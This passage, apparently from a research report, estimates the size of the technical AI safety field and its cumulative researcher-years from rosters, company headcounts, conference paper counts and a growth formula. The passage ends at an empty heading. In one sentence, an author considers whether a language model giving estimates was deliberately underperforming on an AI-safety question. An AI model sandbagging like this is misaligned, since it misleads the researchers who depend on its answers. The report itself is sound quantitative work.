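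These figures may be less contradictory than they look. If a field has about 40 full-time researchers and a larger group of occasional contributors, one person could count 30 researchers and another could count 100.

One error works in the opposite direction, making the early totals too low. A list compiled in 2025 will tend to miss groups that had already disappeared, and McAleese's includes only three closed organisations. It omits Ought, a research nonprofit that worked on breaking hard questions into easier ones, and Google Brain, which had some safety researchers in 2016. Including the missing groups would add a few people to the early totals, but surely not as many as the 40 or so people counted at three organisations in 2016 by assuming constant sizes.

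### Is the present figure too low?

Another reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for earlier years. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was more than 100. The reader suggested that every year McAleese notices "new" people who have actually been in the field for a long time. If so, the latest count must also be missing people he will notice only later. Based on the size of past revisions, the reader suggested that the true figure for 2025 was 50–100% higher than the count, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

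McAleese called this a good observation and gave two reasons for the revisions. He had added more organisations, and he had switched from assuming straight-line growth to assuming constant sizes. The first reason restates the reader's argument, but the second weakens it, because a change of formula can double the 2016 figure even if no forgotten researchers are found.

The lists suggest that the reader was at least partly right. McAleese's 2022 list had 20 organisations, but 39 of the entries on his 2025 list date from 2022 or earlier, so he had originally missed or left out about half of them. Those 39 now have 386 FTEs, while the 2022 list had about 200. Some of the difference is due to growth since 2022, especially at Anthropic, and some to a looser definition. Still, an undercount of 50% wouldn't be surprising.

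People in the field have also told McAleese that his count left people out. One reader said DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A researcher at the Berkeley center wrote that the 10 FTEs listed for it were a major undercount and that 18 would be closer. He added that the roster measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Many academics do safety work without using the label, and he thought the list had too few Chinese groups in particular. McAleese agreed that the roster is only a proxy for the size of the field.

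The estimates for the Berkeley center show how much these counts depend on judgement. In 2022 McAleese first gave it 30 researchers. A critic went through its staff and found about six people doing anything he recognised as alignment research. McAleese then went back to the center's website, found 40 names including graduate students and interns, and settled on 25. Three years later he put the figure at 10. The center may have changed in that time, but the 2022 estimates of about six and 25 were for the same staff.

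80,000 Hours tried to deal with this uncertainty by combining methods. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, from January 2023, arrives at about 400 people working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them were technical. The technical part combines three estimates:

- One goes through AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and guesses the relevant FTEs at each organisation. Its mean is 196.
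- One adapts Leech's method, which adds a share of ordinary academic computer science. Its mean is 580.
- One adapts McAleese's 2022 roster. Its mean is 267.

The geometric mean of the three estimates is the cube root of 196 × 580 × 267, or about 312. It gives less weight to a single high estimate than the ordinary average, which is 348. The result is close to McAleese's 300 but doesn't independently confirm it, because his roster is one of the three inputs.

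It is hard to count researchers using AI Watch. Rice, who maintains it, last updated it in June 2024, when it listed 9,061 positions. Only 49 were labelled "technical research", and most had no label. Around two thirds had no end date, so someone who left years ago can look like current staff. Elon Musk is listed under three organisations, including OpenAI. Anyone converting these positions into FTEs has to rely mostly on their own judgement, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged.

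Leech's method gives the highest figure because it tries to include academics whom rosters miss. He started with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplied it by the share of their work that might help with alignment:

relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

*C* is the share of AI work that aims at greater capabilities, and *S* is the share that aims at the safety of existing systems. *CS* is the part of capabilities work that also helps with the safety of existing systems. *SL* is the part of that safety work that carries over to much more advanced AI. Nobody knows any of these values well, and the base is so big that small changes in them outweigh everything else in the estimate. A relevant share of 0.1% adds about 90 people, and a share of 1% adds about 900, which is more than McAleese's count for the whole field.

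Leech treated this academic work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at alignment, but still thought it contributed about as much as the dedicated groups. One commenter thought the discount should be larger because alignment needs people who are focused on it. He guessed that the dedicated groups did about 70% of the work by value. The two disagree about whether someone who makes image classifiers more robust is accidentally helping with alignment. If such people count, the field is much larger than rosters of alignment researchers show.

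Technical AI safety as a whole probably had at least 600 FTEs in 2025, and 900 or more is plausible. The narrower figures of 356 and 478 come from the same incomplete list, so they are probably low too, unless Nguyen and Barnett are right that most of the remaining work isn't direct alignment work either.

### Counting safety staff at the AI companies

The largest gap in the roster is at the companies, because outsiders can't see what most employees there do. A reader told McAleese that his numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind seemed surprisingly small. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that the companies were growing so fast that his estimates could easily be too low.

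In March 2026 a journalist tried to get better numbers for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column that Mint also ran. She asked the big AI laboratories how many people they employed on safety, but they declined to answer. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work it out from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Of those 373 people, 119 worked at Anthropic.

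Glass.ai counted broadly. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who are outsiders paid for finding flaws. It also treated security and protecting users' mental health as safety work, along with alignment.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, so a search for safety staff "materially understates" how many people spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply.

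Anthropic's point is a fair criticism of any method that depends on job titles, although the companies have an obvious interest in a higher number and could have settled the matter by publishing one. A LinkedIn profile doesn't show how an engineer's week is divided between safety training and making the same model better at coding. The count of 373 is probably too low for safety staff, but it could be well above the number of alignment researchers because it includes people with other jobs, such as protecting servers or investigating harm to users.

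McAleese's roster has 85 FTEs at these companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and no entry for xAI. Replacing those 85 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 604 to 892. That is close to the bottom of the range his reader had inferred from the pattern of revisions, but much of the increase comes from Glass.ai's wider definition, so it is weak support for that range at best.

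Glass.ai's headcount appears to be the most recent public one as of October 2026. 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates from a professional forecaster, according to Todd, but hasn't published them. In the same undated comment, Todd was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, were working on misalignment. He based this on knowing the organisations in the field. Even the bottom of his range is well above McAleese's 604, so he is either using a broader definition or aware of many people the roster misses.

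### The counts side by side

| Year | Count | Definition | Method | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 18 | All staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute | Spending from AI Impacts, at an assumed $100,000 per person | Too high for technical researchers |
| 2015 | 56 | Technical safety FTEs | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, constant sizes | Too high |
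| 2015 | About 25 | Technical safety FTEs | The same roster with straight-line growth | Unclear: too high for DeepMind, but closed groups are missing |
| 2015 | At most 30 | Researchers on existential risk from AI | One participant's memory | Unclear |
| End of 2016 | About 12 | Technical researchers at MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI | Informal hiring information, AI Impacts | Too low for the field, since it omits academics |
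| 2017 | About 30 | People working on technical safety | Todd's later estimate | Probably too low |
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 | People working on how to make AI safe | 80,000 Hours, method not given | An upper limit |
| 2018 | About 100 | Full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risks | Transformer, method not given | Possibly too high for technical work |
| 2018–2020 | 37 | Full-time researchers among 94 Alignment Forum authors | Leech's personal knowledge | Too low, since it omits people who don't post |
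| 2022 | 277 | Technical safety FTEs, including independents | McAleese's first roster | Probably too low |
| 2022 | About 300 | Technical FTEs on existential risk | Three methods combined, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* | Unclear: its inputs range from 196 to 580 |
| 2025 | 604 | Technical safety FTEs, mostly without independents | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Too low for technical safety, possibly too high for alignment alone |
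| 2025 | About 500 | Policy, governance and advocacy FTEs | The same method on a separate list | Possibly too high |
| March 2026 | 373 | Safety staff at four AI companies, broadly defined | Glass.ai's search of public sources, Olson | Too low for safety staff, probably too high for alignment |

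## What do publication counts show?

Counting papers can reveal academics missing from rosters, such as a professor who studies deceptive language models in an ordinary computer science department.

Most of the recent growth in published safety research comes from people who wouldn't appear on a list of safety organisations. A count posted in 2026 covers the papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, have accepted since 2019. Its compilers looked for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found one for only about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, far too few to explain the drop in the share of papers with a link.

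But publication counts miss some research. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, noted that a considerable amount of the field's interesting research never reached peer-reviewed outlets. Some was on preprint servers, and the rest was in blog posts and their comments. MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work, for security reasons.

Publication counts can also miss work done at companies. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. They had to take some of the papers from company websites because OpenAlex, a large public index of research, held nothing from Anthropic, which has one of the biggest teams on McAleese's roster. They also report that companies increasingly keep their findings internal, and no search will recover those.

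### Two counts of the narrow field

The most detailed narrow count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026). Silva argues that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people, and measured the field to test that claim. The data are 69,290 main-programme papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover ethics and society.

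Silva defines safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The dangers it covers are misalignment, misuse, loss of control, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and other catastrophes. Silva puts discrimination and privacy in a separate ethics class, puts robustness and explanation for narrower models in a reliability class, and counts everything else as general machine learning. Silva chose this narrow definition because it matches the one AI companies use to decide which risks require action.

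Language models did the sorting, in two stages:

1. A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and picked one of the four classes. If unsure, it kept the paper as safety or ethics. This left 3,172 safety papers.
2. A second DeepSeek model reread those papers with a much longer prompt and judged whether safety was a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal. Dropping the side notes left 2,182.

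The count of three conferences gives similar results for the same years:

| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva) | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021–2022 | 126 | 0.7% | 79 | 0.8% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 744 | 6.1% |
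| Total | 2,182 | 3.1% | 1,320 | 3.2% |

The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two counts probably share mistakes. Silva's ten conferences include the other three, both projects used DeepSeek models, and their sets of four classes are almost identical. The three-conference count continues into 2026, with 999 safety papers, or 8.3% of the total, before NeurIPS had taken place.

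Silva also reran samples through a model from another company. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in either safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether the concern was more than a side note. But 77% of the papers passed that second test, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One of the paper's authors then reviewed the 34 disagreements in the sample and sided with the original model in 29. The total of 2,182 could easily be off by a few hundred, but errors like these couldn't turn a flat trend into a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

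The definition may exaggerate the rise, though. Silva's rules count an attack on a language model as safety but an attack on an image classifier as reliability. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore be counted as entering the field, even though their work had changed little. The models were also given only titles and abstracts, so a paper can be counted as safety because its author has started describing the work that way. The conferences also nearly tripled in size, so the share of safety papers rose about 13-fold while their number rose 38-fold.

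Three topics make up 72% of the 2,182 papers: interpretability (761), red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave (422), and alignment training (398). Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together have 28 papers. Silva takes this as a sign that researchers in the field rarely study the catastrophes they warn about. That may be partly true, but the study left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of this work probably appears.

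The number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same between 2020 and 2025, while the number of other safety papers grew. Silva writes that agent foundations almost disappeared, and its share of safety papers did fall from 17.6% to 0.6%, but those percentages work out to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. The event dataset that begins in 2005 shows a similar pattern.

A stricter count could include only the 548 papers on alignment training, scalable oversight and agent foundations. Some of those will still be refinements of RLHF by people who regard it as ordinary machine learning.

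### The broad count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project whose researchers are at Georgetown University, looked at a much larger literature. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. These figures are rough, since ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives a total of about 1.2 million AI articles, which would make the share 2.5%.

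ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, gives about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023, still around 2% of AI research. In its latest data, for 2019–2024, ETO lists 11,829 articles with an American author and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. The three estimates cover overlapping periods, so adding them together would count some articles more than once.

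To get these numbers, ETO trained a machine-learning model to recognise articles that fit what it calls "a very broad definition" of AI safety. ETO warns that the model produces false positives, and the count leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so the total could be too high or too low.

The research clusters that ETO found show which topics make the difference:

- Algorithmic fairness and gender bias would normally be ethics under Silva's rules.
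- Explainable machine learning would mostly be reliability, unless it gives general insight into how models work.
- Out-of-distribution detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike the training data, would usually be reliability.
- Data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data, would probably be safety for a language model and reliability for a small image classifier.

ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles also shows this. The list includes Robert Bosch, an engineering company known for car parts, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

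*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) makes it possible to separate the effect of the definition on the gap from the effect of searching more places, because it applies a fairly broad definition to many of the same conferences that Silva covered. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 2,959 matched only ethics keywords.

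Silva compared the two sets of labels. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller's language model had classed as safety, Silva's first stage labeled only 27% as safety. Another 31% were labeled reliability and 32% general machine learning. Some of the general machine learning papers used safety words in a different sense, such as reinforcement learning that acts "conservatively". A broader definition of safety can therefore make the field look almost four times as large at the same conferences, even before adding ethics. The rest of the gap comes from ETO's search of journals and conferences around the world.

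The broad count gives safety a smaller share of AI research (2%) than the narrow count does (6.4% in 2025) because their denominators differ. ETO divides by more than a million articles, including much applied work, while Silva divides by the output of ten selective conferences, so their percentages can't be compared.

### Is the broad definition right?

ETO's choice was controversial. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that people in the field had both criticized and praised the widening of "AI safety" beyond existential risks.

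Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give the fullest defence of the broad definition in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who approach the subject from other directions and misleads the public about the field. They add that it could turn people who doubt those risks against safety measures in general. In their view, AI safety continues older safety engineering, such as the work that keeps aircraft from breaking up, and has always included practical problems with existing systems.

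For evidence, they searched two academic databases in November 2023 for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". After adding papers cited by or related to well-known ones and screening the results, they had 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and many others were about adversarial attacks or teaching agents to explore safely.

The search terms partly explain that result, since a search for "robust" will find papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out most preprints and the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. Still, they kept a paper only if its stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI, so the researchers did think they were working on safety, and it isn't obvious that anyone else has the right to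 say they weren't.

Under the broad definition, the field already had thousands of papers by the end of 2019, a year before Silva found 34. In an older study, Juric and colleagues searched for papers from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, including fairness, privacy and explainability, and adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results were relevant. They give no overall total, but "machine learning" was a keyword on 3,052 of the articles, "decision trees" on 1,017 and "fuzzy systems" on 929. Activity rose sharply after 2015, with interpretability contributing most, while reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely halt a system) got little attention.

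The narrow definition is better for judging whether alignment has had enough work to reach agreement, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have a good case about who should get to use the words "AI safety". A paper on making decision trees robust to noise may be excellent safety research, but it doesn't help settle whether a very capable system would keep the aims its developers gave it. Safety and ethics researchers also tend to work separately. In Roytburg and Miller's network of authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. A fairness researcher's year of work is therefore unlikely to change many minds about scheming.

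### From papers to researcher-years

To estimate the effort behind the papers, multiply the number of papers by the researcher-years each one took. There seems to be no direct measurement of researcher-years per paper, so the table assumes one to two.

| Papers counted | Number | At one researcher-year each | At two researcher-years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, scalable oversight and agent foundations, 2020–2025 (Silva) | 548 | About 550 | About 1,100 |
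| All narrow safety, 2020–2025 (Silva) | 2,182 | About 2,200 | About 4,400 |
| Narrow safety plus ethics, 2020–2025 (Silva) | 6,408 | About 6,400 | About 12,800 |
| Broad safety, 2017–2022 (ETO) | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Broad safety, 2019–2024 (ETO, from the American share) | 56,000 | 56,000 | 112,000 |

The choice of definition changes the answer by a factor of ten or more, while the assumed rate changes it by two.

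The closest thing to evidence on the publication rate is *Position*, an article about overcrowded conferences by Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025). Using a public database of computer science publications, they divided the number of AI papers by the number of "effective faculty", counting a professor who works in three areas as a third of a person in each. They found more than 4.5 papers a year per professor, about double the figure of a decade earlier. In their abstract, they call this a "per-author" rate, but the divisor excludes the students and postdocs who do much of the work on those papers.

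If a professor's whole group produces 4.5 papers a year, one researcher-year per paper means a group of 4.5 full-time researchers, and two means a group of nine. Both are believable sizes for a university group, so the assumed range is plausible. But because of the doubling, a single rate may not fit every year. Unless groups also doubled in size, a paper from 2024 took less work than one from 2014.

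The number of researcher-years per paper may be higher at dedicated safety organisations. The three-conference count includes 150 papers from 2026 with links to a safety organisation, programme or funder, and McAleese's 2025 roster had 604 FTEs. That is about four researcher-years per paper, or 2.4 if NeurIPS adds another 100 papers. The true figure could be higher, because the roster probably misses staff and some of the 150 papers are by academics who only received a grant. But these people also write preprints, reports and forum posts, so conference papers are only part of their output.

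For ETO's articles, though, even one researcher-year each may be too much. The 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022 average 200,000 a year. Leech's starting estimate was 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI, or about half a researcher-year per article. Including students and company researchers might double that. At half a researcher-year each, ETO's 30,000 articles would represent 15,000 researcher-years.

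Rejected papers make the totals too low if the rate covers only the time spent on accepted ones. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, so the real effort would be three to five times the estimate if every rejected paper were abandoned and had taken as much work as an accepted one. The correction must be smaller than that, because authors usually revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere, and one project may be rejected several times before it is accepted. But Chen and colleagues point out that AI research dates so quickly that a paper may no longer be novel enough by its second submission. A rate based on the size of a whole research group already includes the time spent on rejected papers, so correcting for rejections as well would count that time twice.

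Estimating effort from authors instead of papers causes the opposite error, because some co-authors work only part-time on the research. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors for their 6,442 papers. Treating each author as a full researcher-year would give 3.2 researcher-years per paper, but only 22% of those authors had more than one paper in the set. Some of the others must be newcomers or people who mostly publish elsewhere, and the data lacked the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. But many probably spent a few months on a safety project and then went back to other work. Strauss and colleagues had a similar problem with institutions. Their paper count fell by around two-fifths when they credited each institution only with its share of a paper's authors.

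Work that never becomes a conference paper is the hardest to correct for. Riedel and Deibel, who built a database of research on the safety of very powerful AI, found about 360 conventional articles, books and reports from safety organisations between 2016 and 2020. That is around 72 a year, including some on strategy and governance, compared with the 34 papers Silva found at ten conferences in 2020. Riedel and Deibel also collected about 570 other items, such as blog posts and older work, without trying to be complete. If only half of the narrow field's effort went into the kind of papers Silva counted, the estimate for 2020–2025 would rise to between 4,400 and 8,700 researcher-years. Riedel and Deibel warn that counting papers has "massive" drawbacks as a way to measure research.

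The missing half, if it is half, is probably spread unevenly over the years. At one to two researcher-years per paper, Silva's count implies 34 to 68 researcher-years in 2020, when Leech knew of 37 people working on alignment full-time and there were certainly others. For 2025 it implies about 1,300 to 2,600, at least twice McAleese's roster. Paper counts understate the research done in the years when the field mostly wrote for its own forums. By 2025 they include a large amount of work by people outside the safety organisations, some of whom might not consider their work AI safety.

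## How many researcher-years have been spent in total?

Technical AI safety had received roughly 3,000 researcher-years of work by the end of 2025. Nobody kept the yearly records needed to count this directly, so the total is estimated from the field's present size and growth rate, assuming steady growth. Papers provide only a loose check on it. Except where another source is named, the totals below are this report's own calculations from McAleese's numbers.

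### The formula for a growing field

Suppose a field has *N* FTE researchers now and its workforce has always grown at a continuous rate *g*. Each year the workforce becomes exp(*g*) times as large, where exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. McAleese's 21% is an annual growth rate, so exp(*g*) = 1.21 and *g* = ln 1.21 ≈ 0.191.

On this assumption, the workforce *s* years ago was *N* × exp(−*gs*). Adding up the work that those people did at every moment since the field started *T* years ago gives its cumulative effort:

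*C* = ∫₀ᵀ *N* exp(−*gs*) d*s* = (*N* ÷ *g*) × [1 − exp(−*gT*)]

The same result follows without calculus. At a growth rate of 0.191, the field gains 0.191 of a researcher for every researcher-year it works, so over its whole life it has gained *g* × *C* researchers. That gain must also equal today's workforce minus the *N*₀ people the field started with. Therefore:

*C* = (*N* − *N*₀) ÷ *g*

In this second version, the starting date matters little because it affects the total only through *N*₀, which is tiny compared with *N* if the field started with a handful of people. Cumulative effort is then close to *N* ÷ *g*, and effective age is close to 1 ÷ *g*, or about 5.2 years at 21% growth.

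In the earlier example, a field growing by 20% a year had an effective age of just under six years, on the assumption that everyone employed at the end of a year had worked since January. If people join throughout the year instead, the effective age is 5.5 years.

### 604 people growing at 21% a year

The central case assumes that the workforce at the end of 2025 was the 604 technical FTEs given in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and that it had always grown by 21% a year. Each starting date in the table means 1 January of that year. The last column assumes the same growth rate through 2026.

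| Starting date | Calendar age at end of 2025 | Implied workforce at the start | Researcher-years by end of 2025 | Effective age | Researcher-years by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, Wiener's article | 66 years | 0.002 | 3,170 | 5.2 years | 3,830 |
| 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* | 25 years | 5 | 3,140 | 5.2 years | 3,810 |
| 2016, *Concrete Problems* | 10 years | 90 | 2,700 | 4.5 years | 3,360 |
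| 2021, the first full year after GPT-3 | 5 years | 233 | 1,950 | 3.2 years | 2,610 |

Moving the starting date from 2021 back to 2001 makes the field five times as old but the total number of researcher-years only about 1.6 times as large. Going back to 1960 adds 27 researcher-years, but these are an artifact of the formula, which assumes that a small fraction of a person was working on the problem throughout the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s.

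About half of the total researcher-years came after May 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At this rate, the workforce doubles every 3.6 years, so each doubling period contains about as much work as all the years before it.

The central case probably overstates the early years. It implies 90 researchers at the start of 2016, whereas estimates for 2015 ranged from about 25 to 56. As a result, it puts about 440 researcher-years between 2001 and 2015, while straight-line growth would put about 140 there. Today's 604 people would need about nine months to do 440 researcher-years of work, or 12 weeks to do 140. Starting the count in 2016 rather than 2001 would therefore reduce the total by at most a seventh.

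Researcher-years measure labour, not who had the important ideas, so this isn't meant to dismiss the people who spent a decade on the problem when hardly anyone else would.

The roster also gives each organisation's size and its opening and closing years, so it can be used to check the formula. Multiplying size by years open and adding the results gives about 3,480 researcher-years since 2001. If organisations opened and closed halfway through the year on average, the total is 3,150, almost exactly the formula's answer. The formula is therefore a fair summary of McAleese's data, but this check can't show that the data are right, because he fitted the 21% growth rate to the same roster, with the same assumption that organisations never change size. Assuming straight-line growth instead cuts the total to about 1,920.

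Including 2026 adds about 665 researcher-years, more than the central-case total for 2001 to 2015. But this figure assumes that the workforce grows from 604 to 731 during 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count for that year.

### Changing the assumptions

All the totals in this table run from the start of 2001 to the end of 2025.

| Assumption | FTEs at end of 2025 | Annual growth | Researcher-years |
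|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 604 | 21% | 3,140 |
| Slightly faster growth | 604 | 25% | 2,700 |
| 100 researchers in 2018 | 604 | 29% | 2,350 |
| 25 researchers in 2015 | 604 | 37% | 1,900 |
| True workforce always 50% above the count | 906 | 21% | 4,710 |
| True workforce always 100% above the count | 1,208 | 21% | 6,280 |
| True workforce 100% above the count now, but 25 in 2015 | 1,208 | 47% | 3,120 |
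| Non-technical staff included | 1,104 | 21% for technical staff, 30% for the rest | 5,050 |
| Evaluation, security and forecasting groups excluded | 478 | 21% | 2,490 |
| Interpretability groups excluded as well | 356 | 21% | 1,850 |

Faster growth makes the total smaller because, with today's workforce fixed at 604, it means fewer people were working in every earlier year. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum post from March 2026, quotes a growth estimate from Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS. He put the field's growth at about 25% a year, but he was citing McAleese's work, so his figure is a less precise version of the same evidence. Transformer's figures for 2018 and 2025 are a better alternative, and they imply growth of 29% a year.

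Some older headcounts would lower the total further. McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), cites a Vox article that estimated about 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2020. Growing from 50 to 604 in five years requires 65% growth a year, and the cumulative total would be only about 1,200 researcher-years. But that growth rate implies about 135 researchers in 2022, less than half of what the two most careful counts found for that year. Vox probably used a narrower definition than McAleese, so part of the apparent growth would come from the change in definition.

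The undercount rows use the 50–100% correction that one of McAleese's readers suggested. If the roster missed the same proportion of people every year, this correction raises the total to between 4,700 and 6,300 researcher-years. Including academics in neighbouring areas, with their work valued as in Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, would also roughly double the total.

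An undercount that is mostly recent would change the total much less. Suppose there were 1,208 researchers at the end of 2025 but only about 25 in 2015, which would fit one participant's memory of at most 30. The total is then 3,120, almost the same as in the central case, because the higher recent numbers offset the lower early ones. Effective age halves to 2.6 years. The reader who proposed the undercount thought that the uncounted people had already been in the field for years, which supports the larger totals. That reader and the participant could both be partly right.

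Non-technical staff add about 1,900 researcher-years if their number grew 30% a year, as McAleese estimates. That rate is hard to interpret because he fitted a straight line to the non-technical data, and a straight line has no constant percentage growth rate. Multiplying the size of each group on that roster by the number of years it has been open gives about 2,860 instead. These years belong in a separate total when judging whether alignment researchers should have reached agreement by now, because a lawyer who spends a year on AI liability rules may do more good than another paper on reward models but isn't trying to settle how to align a system.

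The total depends most on the size of the current workforce, *N*. A 10% error in *N* changes the total by 10%, and a 10% error in *g* changes it by nearly as much in the opposite direction, but people disagree far more about *N*. Going from 356 to 1,208 FTEs multiplies the total by 3.4. If the current workforce stays at 604, the growth rates in the table between 21% and 37% change the total by a factor of about 1.7. Choosing 2001 or 2021 as the starting date changes it by a factor of 1.6. Most of the uncertainty in the total is therefore about who counts as doing alignment research today, which better historical records wouldn't resolve.

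A reasonable estimate is that technical AI safety had received about 3,000 researcher-years by the end of 2025, with 2,000 to 6,000 plausible. By the end of 2026, the central estimate would be about 3,800, with a range of roughly 2,600 to 7,600. The formula gives about 2,160 researcher-years for 2020–2025, which roughly agrees with the 2,200 to 4,400 estimated from the narrow paper count. Alignment without evaluation, interpretability and the other neighbouring subjects has probably had at least a third less.

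### Ten thousand person-years?

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a much higher estimate of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years since 2001, with a geometric mean near 10,000. The author wanted to compare alignment with older engineering problems and asked language models for most of the numbers.

Part of the gap comes from different criteria. The author thought that McAleese had counted only people whose employers list them as full-time safety researchers, and wanted to count everyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety or alignment, weighted by that time. This includes academics, independent researchers, and staff at companies and government institutes, but excludes people who work on safety only incidentally. That is a sensible definition of an FTE, but there are no data on the number of part-time contributors, so the models' estimates of that number are guesses.

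They made seven estimates. The last column of this table shows how many FTEs there would have to be now for each estimate to be right, if the workforce had grown by 21% a year since 2001.

| Model and evidence | Person-years | FTEs required now |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, McAleese's stricter criteria | 5,000–7,500 | 960–1,440 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, wider criteria, mainly McAleese's data | 3,500–7,900 | 670–1,520 |
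| Claude 4.6, wider criteria, mainly McAleese's data | 3,800–12,600 | 730–2,420 |
| Claude Opus, wider criteria and web research, first attempt | 4,500–12,000 | 870–2,310 |
| Claude Opus, wider criteria and web research, second attempt | 5,300–8,700 | 1,020–1,670 |
| ChatGPT, wider criteria and web research, first attempt | 9,000–23,000 | 1,730–4,420 |
| ChatGPT, wider criteria and web research, second attempt | 12,000–26,000 | 2,310–5,000 |

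The author found no clear reason why ChatGPT's two estimates from web research were so much higher than Claude's. Most of the difference came from the multiplier each model applied to McAleese's numbers to allow for omissions and the wider criteria. The evidence doesn't determine this multiplier, so each model could choose almost any value, which is enough to explain the difference. The author also considered whether one of the models was deliberately doing badly on a question about AI safety, but couldn't work out whether such a model would aim too high or too low.

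The first row is the easiest to check, and it looks wrong. The author says it estimates a smaller quantity than the others, yet its lower end of 5,000 is above those of three estimates that use the wider criteria. It is also too high for McAleese's own data, which give at most about 3,480 researcher-years for technical staff. Claude may have included the non-technical organisations. Adding up both rosters with sizes held constant gives about 6,340, close to the middle of the estimate's range.

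For the final range, the author took the lowest and highest of the six estimates with wider criteria and added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research into how language models learn, reasoning that safety work depends on it much as steam-engine safety depended on thermodynamics. Claude's estimate for this research was narrower, at 400 to 600. The resulting range is 3,600 to about 27,000 person-years, and its geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two figures) is about 9,900.

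This range isn't a confidence interval, because it simply runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. More estimates can widen it but not narrow it, and its geometric mean depends only on those two extremes. Leaving out ChatGPT's two attempts with web research would lower the top of the range to 13,800 and the geometric mean to about 7,000. The author openly called the range a loose estimate and kept it broad so that it would be easy to defend.

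A total of 10,000 person-years would require about 1,900 FTEs working on technical AI safety now, or more if the field has grown faster than 21% a year. That is three times McAleese's count and well above the 1,200 his reader suggested. It would fit Benjamin Todd's belief that thousands of people work on misalignment, if most of them work on it close to full-time. So 10,000 is possible on the wider criteria, but it isn't evidence against the central case, because the models' estimates start from the same roster and the difference comes from the models themselves. The top of the range would require about 5,200 FTEs, and no published headcount of people devoted to AI safety is close to that.

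### Why most of the work is always recent

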